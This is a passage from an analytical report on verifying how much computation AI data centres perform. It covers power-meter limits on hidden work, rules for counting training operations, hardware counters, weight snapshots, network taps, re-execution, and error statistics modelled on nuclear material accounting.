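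Energy use also depends, less obviously, on the data values. Two matrices of the same size need the same number of multiplications, but the chip uses more energy if many bits change between one number and the next. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) gives these bit flips as the likely reason random numbers make a chip draw more power. In a 2022 experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, cited in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower. That is 1.74 times as much energy per operation, close to Kimpson and colleagues' figure.

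The small effect of memory access is specific to the test. Reading from a chip's main memory takes much more energy than reading from its cache, a difference that *EnergAIzer* (2026), a method of estimating chip power, takes into account. But large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so memory access adds little energy per operation. Work that constantly fetches new data, such as generating text for a few users at a time, would probably show a much wider range.

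Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage because the computing centre did not let them fix the clock. They therefore assumed that voltage can vary by about 10% either way. Since energy depends on the square of voltage, the ratio of the highest energy to the lowest is (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

### How much work a power meter can miss

The operator controls all four factors, and the verifier can't read any of them from a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared work that the meter cannot exclude, divided by the machine's capacity over the same period. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could hide undeclared work equal to a tenth of capacity. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work may use a faster format than the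 declared one.

This resembles asking how much plutonium a thief could remove without raising an alarm, but the uncertainty has a different source. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect, that nobody can falsify its readings, and that the verifier has confirmed the declared work by other means, such as re-execution. The remaining uncertainty is about how much energy an operation uses, and repeated readings can't average it away.

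The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip uses more energy than the declared work could possibly explain. To stay below that level, a dishonest operator would run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the energy saved on cheap undeclared operations. If declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy available limits undeclared work to

β_energy = [h(r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden

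Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, F_max is the peak speed in the declared format and r_hidden is the lowest cost of an undeclared operation. The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that is left:

β_time = γ(1 − h)

where γ is the peak speed in the undeclared format divided by the peak speed in the declared one. The smaller of the two limits applies.

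For an A100 with declared work in 16-bit format and undeclared work in 8-bit integers, the inputs are:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| r_low to r_high | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 16-bit multiplications with different data and memory use |
| r_hidden | 0.51 pJ | Extra 8-bit multiplications of zeros |
| ΔP₀ | 41.2 W | Power of an idle chip in different states |
| F_max | 312 trillion operations/s | Nvidia's 16-bit rating |
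| γ | 2 | Nvidia's 8-bit rating divided by its 16-bit rating |

To find r_hidden, Kimpson and colleagues filled a ten-second window with a fixed amount of declared work, a varying amount of extra work, and idle time. Each extra 8-bit operation added 0.53 picojoules, but they used 0.51, the lower end of the statistical margin. This is less than the 0.786 in the earlier test because it leaves out the overhead, which the chip would have drawn anyway. The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts for a chip that had not yet started work to 96.2 watts just after heavy use. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each figure widens the gap between them to 41.2 watts.

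With these inputs, the two limits are

β_energy = 2.14h + 0.26

β_time = 2 − 2h

Declaring more work lets the operator hide more energy use but leaves less time for undeclared work. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the energy and time limits on undeclared work are equal and β is 1.16.

A calculation in watts gives the same result. At h = 0.42, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations a second. The verifier has to allow for 2.19 picojoules per operation, or 287 watts, but the operator uses only 1.10 picojoules, or 144 watts. This frees 143 watts, and keeping the overhead at its minimum frees another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 watts can power 361 trillion undeclared operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work takes 42% of the time at peak speed. The undeclared work just fits in the other 58%, because the chip can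 perform up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

A power meter alone hardly limits undeclared work on an A100, even when the verifier knows the declared format. The worst case is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that one schedule can combine the most energy-efficient declared and undeclared work with the lowest overhead, which may be impossible. It also uses Nvidia's peak speeds; with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, β falls to 0.91. However, they demonstrated a lower limit of 0.41, so the problem doesn't depend on the pessimistic assumptions.

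### Reducing the uncertainty

Kimpson and colleagues then worked out how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it, and the last column converts β into hours of work at the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| What the verifier adds | Input that changes | β | Hidden work in a 720-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked number format | Starting point | 1.16 | 835 hours |
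| Re-execution at a known clock speed | Declared range shrinks from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 245 hours |
| Assumption about the type of undeclared work | r_hidden rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 51 hours |
| Narrower overhead range | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 42 hours |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure the energy that the declared job needs on trusted hardware, with the real data, so the operator can no longer claim that a low-energy job needed a lot of energy. Some error remains because no two chips are identical. Across three more A100s, the energy figures agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules. They did not test different firmware, cooling or chip models. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, which they give as a possible value for chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54.

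This step works only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the job. Otherwise the operator could run it at a lower voltage than the verifier did and save up to about a third of the energy. β would then stay at around 1, measuring the declared job's energy would have almost no benefit, and the lower figures in the table would have no basis.

No deployable method yet provides this information. The chip could report its own clock speed and sign the report, but the verifier would have to trust hardware and software that the operator controls. The site could lock all its chips to one speed, if someone found a way to verify the lock. Kimpson and colleagues' third idea is to place an antenna beside the rack, since circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency. The verifier could then work out the voltage from the chip's known relationship between voltage and speed.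 Researchers have picked up magnetic signals from a graphics chip's power circuits, but nobody has shown that an antenna can measure clock speeds in a working data centre when the operator is trying to prevent it.

The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator wants useful results. The floor of 0.51 picojoules is the energy used per operation when multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To find a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted most of its calculations to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Two configurations used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, at least about five times as much as multiplying zeros. The new floor is 2.53 picojoules, the lower end of the margin around the 2.54 figure.

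This is a reasonable estimate for one kind of work, but a verifier can't enforce it. Useful work might use less energy if its data contains many zeros or its program is more efficient. The formula divides everything else by r_hidden, so the result is sensitive to it. A floor of 1.5 picojoules, for instance, would raise β from 0.071 to about 0.12.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider assuming that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, because an operator stealing capacity for a large training run would need them. That removes the advantage of the faster format and reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. They can't combine this assumption with the Pythia figure, which comes from 8-bit work. The assumption is also weaker for newer chips. For example, Parshall's estimate of how many H100s a secret run would need uses the chip's 8-bit floating-point speed, which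 is twice its 16-bit speed.

The final step narrows the range for the overhead. In the worst case, a chip is busy with declared or undeclared work for the whole period, so it can't draw as little power as a chip that hasn't been started. Excluding the unstarted chip raises the minimum from 62.9 to 73.4 watts and lowers β to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from the overhead. If a trusted instrument could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030, or about 22 hours a month.

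### From the test chip to a real meter

All these figures come from A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips have different formats, voltages and power controls, so each chip model would need its own measurements. The formulas would still apply, but the A100 figures can't show whether β would be higher or lower on a GB200.

Even on the A100, β could exceed 1.16, because the clock stayed within 3% of the same speed in the main tests and a real operator could vary it much more. If a lower voltage cut the lowest-energy declared operation from 1.10 to 0.73 picojoules, β would rise to about 1.28, not counting any energy saved on the undeclared work.

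Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, which a verifier could not trust in practice. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation that suggests power readings from its chips have an error of 5%. Kimpson and colleagues used the same figure, but found that Nvidia had published it for older generations of chips and gives no figure for the A100's energy counter.

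A trusted meter outside the chip would add uncertainty, because it would also record conversion losses and perhaps cooling. For an H100 server that draws 1 kW per chip, an error of five percentage points in the cooling share is 50 watts per chip, which is more than the whole overhead uncertainty in the A100 tests. Separate meters on the cooling equipment would reduce this error, but they wouldn't separate a chip's idle power from the power it uses for operations.

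The calculation uses only total energy, so it ignores how power varies over time. Those variations can help identify the kind of work, as in Kimpson's recordings of supply current. They might also limit how much work fits into a period, because a chip can't change its speed and power arbitrarily fast. Kimpson and colleagues leave that for later research.

They also do not give a figure for a whole data centre. An operator with many chips can choose which of them run the declared work, in which format and at what speed, while a shared meter records only the total. Heavy declared use of one chip leaves little time for anything else on it, but the operator could keep some chips in a building fully occupied with declared work and leave others free, so the limit for a single chip does not carry over directly.

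## Counting operations and keeping records of them

Many AI rules set thresholds in operations, which a verifier can only estimate from power readings. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model normally has to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce any serious risks. Nobody can store an operation or measure it again later, so to check a declared total, a verifier needs an agreed definition of what to count and a record made while the chips were running.

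### What to count

Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that honestly declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The chips repeated many calculations to save memory. The declaration leaves out these repeats, as MFU does, while a count at the chip would include them, as HFU does. A verifier who didn't know about the repeats might suspect that the operator had used the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP to secretly train another model.

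A rough calculation shows how much repetition to expect. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two more, which raises the total from six to eight and the count for the whole run from 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. That would explain two-thirds of the gap, and the operator would have to account for the rest.

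The total also depends on which computation is counted toward the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only computation that contributes directly to the final model's weights. It would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation of reusable training data, although it notes that the AI Act's preamble suggests counting the latter.

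*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the computing a developer uses on a project, including repeats and abandoned experiments. It argues that a narrower definition would encourage developers to shift work into the exempt categories. For example, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the training cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3.

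Suppose a site performs 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP over several months. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the two approaches give:

| Work | Performed by the chips | Counted by Erben and colleagues | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, without repeats | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repeated calculations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Abandoned experiments | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Generating training data | 2 | 0 | 2 |
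| Answering customers' queries | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 10 | 20 |

The same model took 10^25 FLOP by one standard and twice that by the other. Either standard could work for a law about individual models, but a compute balance has to cover everything the chips did. If the operator declared only the final run, its abandoned experiments would look like secret training. Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. A verifier could use such a report for a balance if it also listed the exempt work. That work includes safety tests, which they would exempt so that developers have no reason to avoid them.

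Totals for different models can overlap. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies of it further with 10^24 each, and merges the copies into one model. Each copy took 9 × 10^24 FLOP including the base, so adding the two totals gives 1.8 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 10^25. Erben and colleagues avoid this double counting by including the shared base only once.

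Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its number format, because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform almost equally well. Since chips are faster in some formats than in others, the same number of operations can take very different amounts of chip time. The rule is harder to apply to designs that replace multiplications with simpler steps. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the usual six operations per parameter and token to about 0.16. But they get this figure by dividing six by BitNet's energy-saving factor, so it is based on energy use rather than a count of operations.

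Sparsity causes a similar disagreement. Some models contain many weights that are zero, and others use only part of the network for each token. Erben and colleagues count only operations on weights that are active and nonzero. Casper and colleagues also count multiplications by zero if the hardware performs them, which is closer to what a counter on the chip would record.

### Estimating the total from chips and time

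A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues use this information in the following formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s train a model for 30 days at an MFU of 40%, the training compute is 10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If the chips repeated as many calculations as in Scher and Thiergart's example, HFU would be 60%, and using it instead of MFU would give about 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP.

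A second formula needs no information about the chips:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra operations that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two formulas usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two results, and would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. These margins may be acceptable for identifying the largest models, but they are much too wide for a balance. If one formula gives 10^25 and the other 2 × 10^25, the difference could hide a whole run at the EU threshold. The harmonic mean, 1.33 × 10^25, is also closer to the lower figure, which favours a developer that under-reports.

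Both formulas rely on figures from the developer, so a developer who lied consistently could pass the comparison. Regulators could get the chip figures from the cloud company instead, but these would give only an upper limit on the size of a run. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider, and a developer could spread a run across several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose cloud audits that use the same kind of calculation. They rate the audits as moderately effective and note that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

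### Operation counters

Counting each chip's operations would remove the need to assume a utilisation. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and could count its operations, among other tasks. An enclosure around both would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that such hardware was two to five years away. They thought one version might take less than two years to design and test, and that operators could then add it to existing chips.

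Another option is to build record-keeping into the AI chip. Baker and colleagues describe how this could work with secure boot, a feature that prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software would make the chip sign a certificate for each result, showing which code and data produced it, and could stop the operator from deleting certificates. A limited open-source version already exists, and several manufacturers have introduced or announced related security features.

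However, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after selling a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Rival states might also refuse to trust any chip that the other side had designed or made. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give very low priority to chips that both sides trust. Each side would instead use its own equipment to check the other's.

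Even a perfect counter would provide only a total. A reading of 1.5 × 10^25 operations doesn't show whether the last 5 × 10^24 repeated earlier ones or were used for a second model. To find out, the verifier needs a record of what the chips computed.

### Commitments and weight snapshots

The operator will normally keep this record, so the verifier has to be sure that nobody changes it later. One solution is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The operator sends the verifier a hash of its code, data or results before or during a job. If the verifier later asks for the file, only the original will match the hash.

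Sending the hash commits the operator to one version of its records before it knows which parts the verifier will check. But the hash doesn't show that the records are accurate, because a false record also matches its own hash.

Shavit's 2023 proposal therefore added evidence from the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy the model weights in its memory. The operator would store the copy, and the verifier would receive a hash of it. Later, the operator would have to supply a training transcript that leads to those weights, including the settings, the training data in order and intermediate versions of the model. The firmware would make these copies whether or not the operator had declared the job, so a secret training run would leave copies that matched no declared run.

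A few snapshots are enough to detect a large run. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10^25 FLOP, and an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model using twice that. Only snapshots from the second half of the run prove a violation. If the second half lasts 30 days, it occupies about 3,900 chips at peak speed. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, 95% of those chips will have at least one from that period. A random chip from the fleet then has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence of the violation, so inspectors who examine 62 chips have a 90% chance of finding some.

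The method depends on firmware that the operator can't alter. AI chips can also run climate models and similar programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt until someone solved that problem.

### Recording network traffic

Cankaya's design moves the recording equipment outside the chips. It uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, and works as follows:

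1. A tap copies all data that enters or leaves a group of servers and calculates hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the data and a list of the jobs that it belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into isolated computers on its own site, which check the data against the hashes.
5. These computers repeat the declared calculation and compare the results. Only a brief verdict leaves the room.

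If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If a calculation gives a different result, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

The taps record undeclared traffic as well, so the operator has to explain everything that crosses the boundary. But they miss work that stays inside it. For services that answer queries, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around a few hundred chips. The chips in a training run exchange far more data, so the boundary might have to enclose the entire cluster, which would leave more room for hidden work. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues point out that installing them would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips.

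Hidden work is of little use if its results can't get out. Cankaya's design therefore includes filters and jamming equipment to stop anyone from sending data out through power cables or by radio. A verifier could also erase the servers' memory by filling it with random data, then ask for random pieces of that data to confirm that no space remains for anything else.

Some of the equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. The complete system is still a design, and Cankaya published the draft partly to invite experts to find mistakes in it.

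### Sampling and re-execution

The verifier can check a random sample of the records. As with missing chips, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false record if 1% are false, whatever the size of the site. But at a large site, 1% of the work can be enough to reach the EU threshold. A million chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 10^27 FLOP in 30 days at an MFU of 40%, and 1% of that is 10^25 FLOP.

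Records also differ in how many operations they represent. If a site has a million records of short queries and ten of long training jobs, a simple random sample will almost certainly miss the training jobs. The verifier should therefore give records that represent more operations a higher chance of being picked.

For a training run, re-execution means repeating short segments. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method from Jia and colleagues. During training, the operator regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at that moment. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains the model from there with the declared data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier does this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured and disconnected from the outside world.

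Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP is divided into 100 equal segments. Repeating five of them takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at an MFU of 40%. If ten of the segments are false, five checks have a 42% chance of finding at least one. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would let the verifier check 50 shorter segments with the same amount of computation, which would raise the chance to over 99% if a tenth of the segments were false.

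The drawback is storage, since a checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, 100 checkpoints need 500 terabytes and 1,000 need 5,000. The operator has to keep them all until the verifier chooses its sample.

### Rounding errors and secrets

Two runs of the same job can produce slightly different results even when the operator is honest. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences grow over many training steps. A verifier using proof of learning therefore accepts a result that is close enough to the declared one, but this also lets a dishonest operator make small changes to the result without being detected.

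Cankaya argues that exact re-execution is possible if the operator records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. When a model is answering queries, only the number of requests processed together keeps changing, and the operator can record it as one number for each pass through the model. A verifier with different chips could imitate the original order of rounding in software. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but hasn't yet made the software efficient.

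Re-execution also requires the operator's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cankaya's isolated room would contain at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. A verdict could leave the room only if all the sets produced the same one. Even then, a malicious computer could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

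Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could eventually replace the isolated room. They let an operator prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved, but they are still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At peak speed, the same chip could do the processing itself in about 0.2 seconds.

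### Correct and complete declarations

Re-execution can show that declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Suppose the operator of a 10,000-chip site declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, and every segment that the verifier repeats gives the right result. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP that month. Repeating more segments would make the verifier surer of the declared 10^25 FLOP without revealing anything about the other 1.6 × 10^25.

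Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier confirm separately that declared work is correct and that it accounts for the use of all known data centres. Shavit makes a similar point about companies that voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts. Publishing them could demonstrate the technology and help establish a standard, but it wouldn't prove that the companies hadn't trained other models in secret.

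Evidence that the records are complete has to come from recording that the operator can't switch off for undeclared jobs. Random weight snapshots, network taps and compulsory certificates can each provide some of this evidence if hidden work can't avoid them. But snapshots leave out exempt chips, taps miss work that stays inside the boundary, and certificates are only as reliable as the chip's security.

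An operator might also declare a real job but overstate how much computing it needed. The excess would cover hidden work, and the books would still balance. Baker and colleagues list some warning signs, such as a job that seems unnecessarily slow or chips that seem to have used more power than the job required. To recognise these signs, the verifier must estimate how efficiently the job could have run.

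As another check, Erben and colleagues suggest using a finished model's test results to estimate how much computing went into it. If a developer claims a model took 10^25 FLOP but it performs like one that took 10^24, the developer should explain why. The estimate is too rough to catch small exaggerations.

A developer could also split one long training run into several short ones to keep each below a legal limit. Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, would require each run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, which would show that the weights had not already been trained. Developers often have good reasons to start from an existing model, so the rule would need an exception for models whose training the verifier had already checked.

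None of these checks is foolproof. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool re-execution as an unsolved research problem. Shavit sees one advantage for the verifier, because the operator has to commit to its records before it knows how the verifier will test them. The verifier can therefore keep some of its tests secret.

### Gaps in the record

Commitments, snapshots and taps preserve knowledge of what happened, like the seals and cameras at a nuclear site, but can't recreate it after a gap. When seals or cameras fail, nuclear inspectors can remeasure the material. But if a network tap fails for two hours, the verifier can rerun the jobs that the operator declared for that time, and that doesn't rule out other work.

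The verifier can still calculate the most computation it could have missed during a gap. In two hours, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. In two weeks, they could perform up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Daily two-hour gaps could add up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP over a year.

A second, independent record can make a gap less serious. If the tap fails but the power meter keeps working, the meter's readings might show that most of the servers were switched off. The verifier could also erase the servers' memory before returning them to normal use, so that nothing from the gap survived unless the operator had already copied it elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that erasing a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and several hours for their disks.

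Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. The checks will deter nobody if operators can blame every failure on faulty equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if verifiers treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to find out how often it fails by accident, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. Some investigations may not find the cause, so the parties also need to decide in advance how much unrecorded time they will accept.

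## Building a discrepancy statistic for compute

The balances of chips, chip-hours, energy and operations each leave a remainder, even when the operator is honest. Nuclear inspectors compare their remainder with sigma-MUF, the spread that measurement error alone would produce. A verifier of computing needs a similar benchmark, but it has to allow for different kinds of error.

### Comparing unaccounted compute with MUF

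Unaccounted compute is

U = C − D

where C is the compute that the verifier estimates the chips used in a period, and D is the part that verified declarations explain, in the same unit. Scher and Thiergart subtract declared use from the total compute that the chips could have supplied. That is the most cautious choice of C, because it counts every idle hour as possible hidden work.

| | MUF | Unaccounted compute |
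|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing stock | Measured, with opposite signs | None |
| Added | Receipts and production | Estimated compute used |
| Subtracted | Shipments, waste and decay | Verified declared use |
| Expected value for an honest operator | Zero | Above zero |
| Main source of error | Instruments | Conversion factors, such as utilisation |
| Result | One figure with a standard deviation | Often a range |

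U is above zero even for an honest operator, because a careful verifier prefers to overestimate C and underestimate D. At the 10,000-chip site, if the verifier assumes an MFU of 50% and the operator achieved 40%, U rises by 1.25 million chip-hours, or 17% of the site's total. The verifier can't subtract this excess because it doesn't know the true MFU.

Nuclear inspectors treat a negative MUF as noise, but a negative U can show that the assumed MFU is too low. At an assumed MFU of 30%, the site's declared jobs would have needed 8.3 million chip-hours, but the site had only 7.2 million. If those jobs really ran, the operator must have reached an MFU of at least 34.7%.

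The result is also often a range. In the power analysis by Kimpson and colleagues, if the meter reading raises no suspicion, the total could be as low as the declared work or as high as the declared work plus the largest load the operator could have hidden. Unaccounted compute can therefore be anywhere from zero to that largest load. The operator decides where in this range the true value falls, so the verifier can't assume that the middle is likelier than the ends.

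A verifier can still compare a range with a limit. The operator passes if the whole range is below the limit and has committed a violation if the whole range is above it. If the limit falls inside the range, the result is ambiguous. For a power meter, the range starts at zero unless the chips used more energy than the declared work could have required. Meter readings can therefore be enough to pass an operator, but they will seldom prove a violation.

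### Shared and independent errors

Suppose the verifier's estimate of the work done by each chip has an error of 5%. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels in the total. If every chip has the same error, none of it cancels. For N similar chips, the relative error in the total is

√(δ_S² + δ_R²/N)

where δ_S is the shared error and δ_R the independent one.

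| Number of chips | Error in the total if each chip's 5% error is independent | Error in the total if all chips share a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.016% | 5% |

At the 10,000-chip site, the independent error is 3,600 chip-hours a month, the output of five chips, while the shared error is 360,000, the output of 500 chips. Even a small shared error dominates, since adding one of 0.5% to the independent 5% raises the error in the site's total from 0.05% to 0.5%.

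Most of the large errors in compute accounting are shared. In a big training run, all the chips run the same software, so a verifier that misjudges the MFU misjudges it for every chip. The chips also use the same number format and, to a large extent, similar data, which determine the energy per operation, so errors in that figure are largely shared too. Differences between individual chips are closer to independent. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy figures for A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and across thousands of chips such differences would mostly cancel. But if the verifier calibrates its estimates on a single reference chip that happens to use 2% more energy than average, that 2% becomes a shared error. Averaging 25 reference chips would reduce it to about 0.4%.

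Nuclear balances have shared errors too, but the same scale weighs the opening and closing stock, so part of the error cancels. A compute verifier can get some of this benefit by measuring both sides of the balance the same way. Suppose a site used 7,200 MWh, including 7,000 MWh for declared work. If identical meters read 2% high for both the site and the re-executed jobs, the measured gap is 204 MWh instead of 200. If the verifier instead used different methods, and estimated the site's total 2% too high and the declared work 2% too low, the gap would be 484 MWh.

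### A significant quantity of compute

Whether any of these errors matters depends on how much hidden compute would be dangerous. By analogy with the nuclear definition, a significant quantity of compute would be the approximate amount at which the possibility of training a model restricted by the agreement cannot be ruled out.

The nearest existing figures are the thresholds in AI laws. The EU's is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same figure from 1 January 2027. These thresholds determine which developers must do things such as publish safety plans and report incidents. They aren't meant to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and the tenfold difference between the EU and state figures shows how much room there is for disagreement.

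A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a developer could train eight of them with 10^26 FLOP. The significant quantity would then have to halve each year to keep covering the same capability. If the number of chips under inspection also doubled each year, the verifier would have to cut its percentage error by three quarters each year to keep detecting that quantity. The IAEA can leave its figure at 8 kg for decades because better engineering can't reduce the plutonium in a bomb indefinitely.

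A significant quantity also needs a detection deadline. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the standard agreement between the IAEA and treaty members defines the objective as "timely detection" of a diversion. Lyman lists the IAEA's goals as one month for 8 kg of separated plutonium, three months for the same amount in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The less processing a material needs before it can go into a bomb, the shorter the deadline. A finished model needs no further processing before use, so a verifier would have to detect a secret training run before it ends.

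### What 5.9% means for a large cluster

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. Without measuring the overhead directly, Kimpson and colleagues could limit hidden work to 5.9% of capacity at best. For this cluster that is about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

This calculation extends a result for one chip to a whole fleet, which Kimpson and colleagues do not do. They also measured A100s, whose peak speed is less than a third of the speed assumed here. If every chip had its own trusted meter and the same limit held for each, the fleet's total could not exceed the sum of the per-chip limits. The average limit per chip does not shrink with the square root of the number of chips, as random error would, because the operator can choose to use the same trick on every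 chip.

With that caveat, the calculation shows how much depends on what the verifier knows. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier adds | Limit as a share of capacity | Hidden compute in 90 days | Multiple of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked number format | 116% | 9.0 × 10^26 | 90 |
| Re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 26 |
| Assumption about the type of hidden work | 7.1% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 |
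| Narrower overhead range | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 |

The limit falls below 10^26 only if the verifier assumes something about the hidden work that it cannot enforce. But 5.9% is a worst case that occurs when declared work uses 97% of the chips' peak capacity, which no large training run achieves. At a more realistic 50%, the same formula gives 5.0%, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The hidden operations would also be 8-bit and spread thinly over the whole cluster, so an operator would probably need more of them to match an ordinary training run.

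An operator who hid 5.9% of capacity every day would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days, so any alarm from a balance closed every 90 days would come too late.

### The large-plant problem

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, sigma-MUF is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss would have to reach about 263 kg, the usual 3.29 times sigma-MUF, before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting it.

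Marvin Miller of MIT published a calculation of this kind in 1990, in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to Lyman, Miller estimated that the Rokkasho plant, which Japan was then planning, could lose 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before annual accounting would reliably detect the loss. Miller thought it reasonable to judge the IAEA by its own goal of 8 kg, partly because national accounting systems strict enough to meet that goal would also deter theft by insiders.

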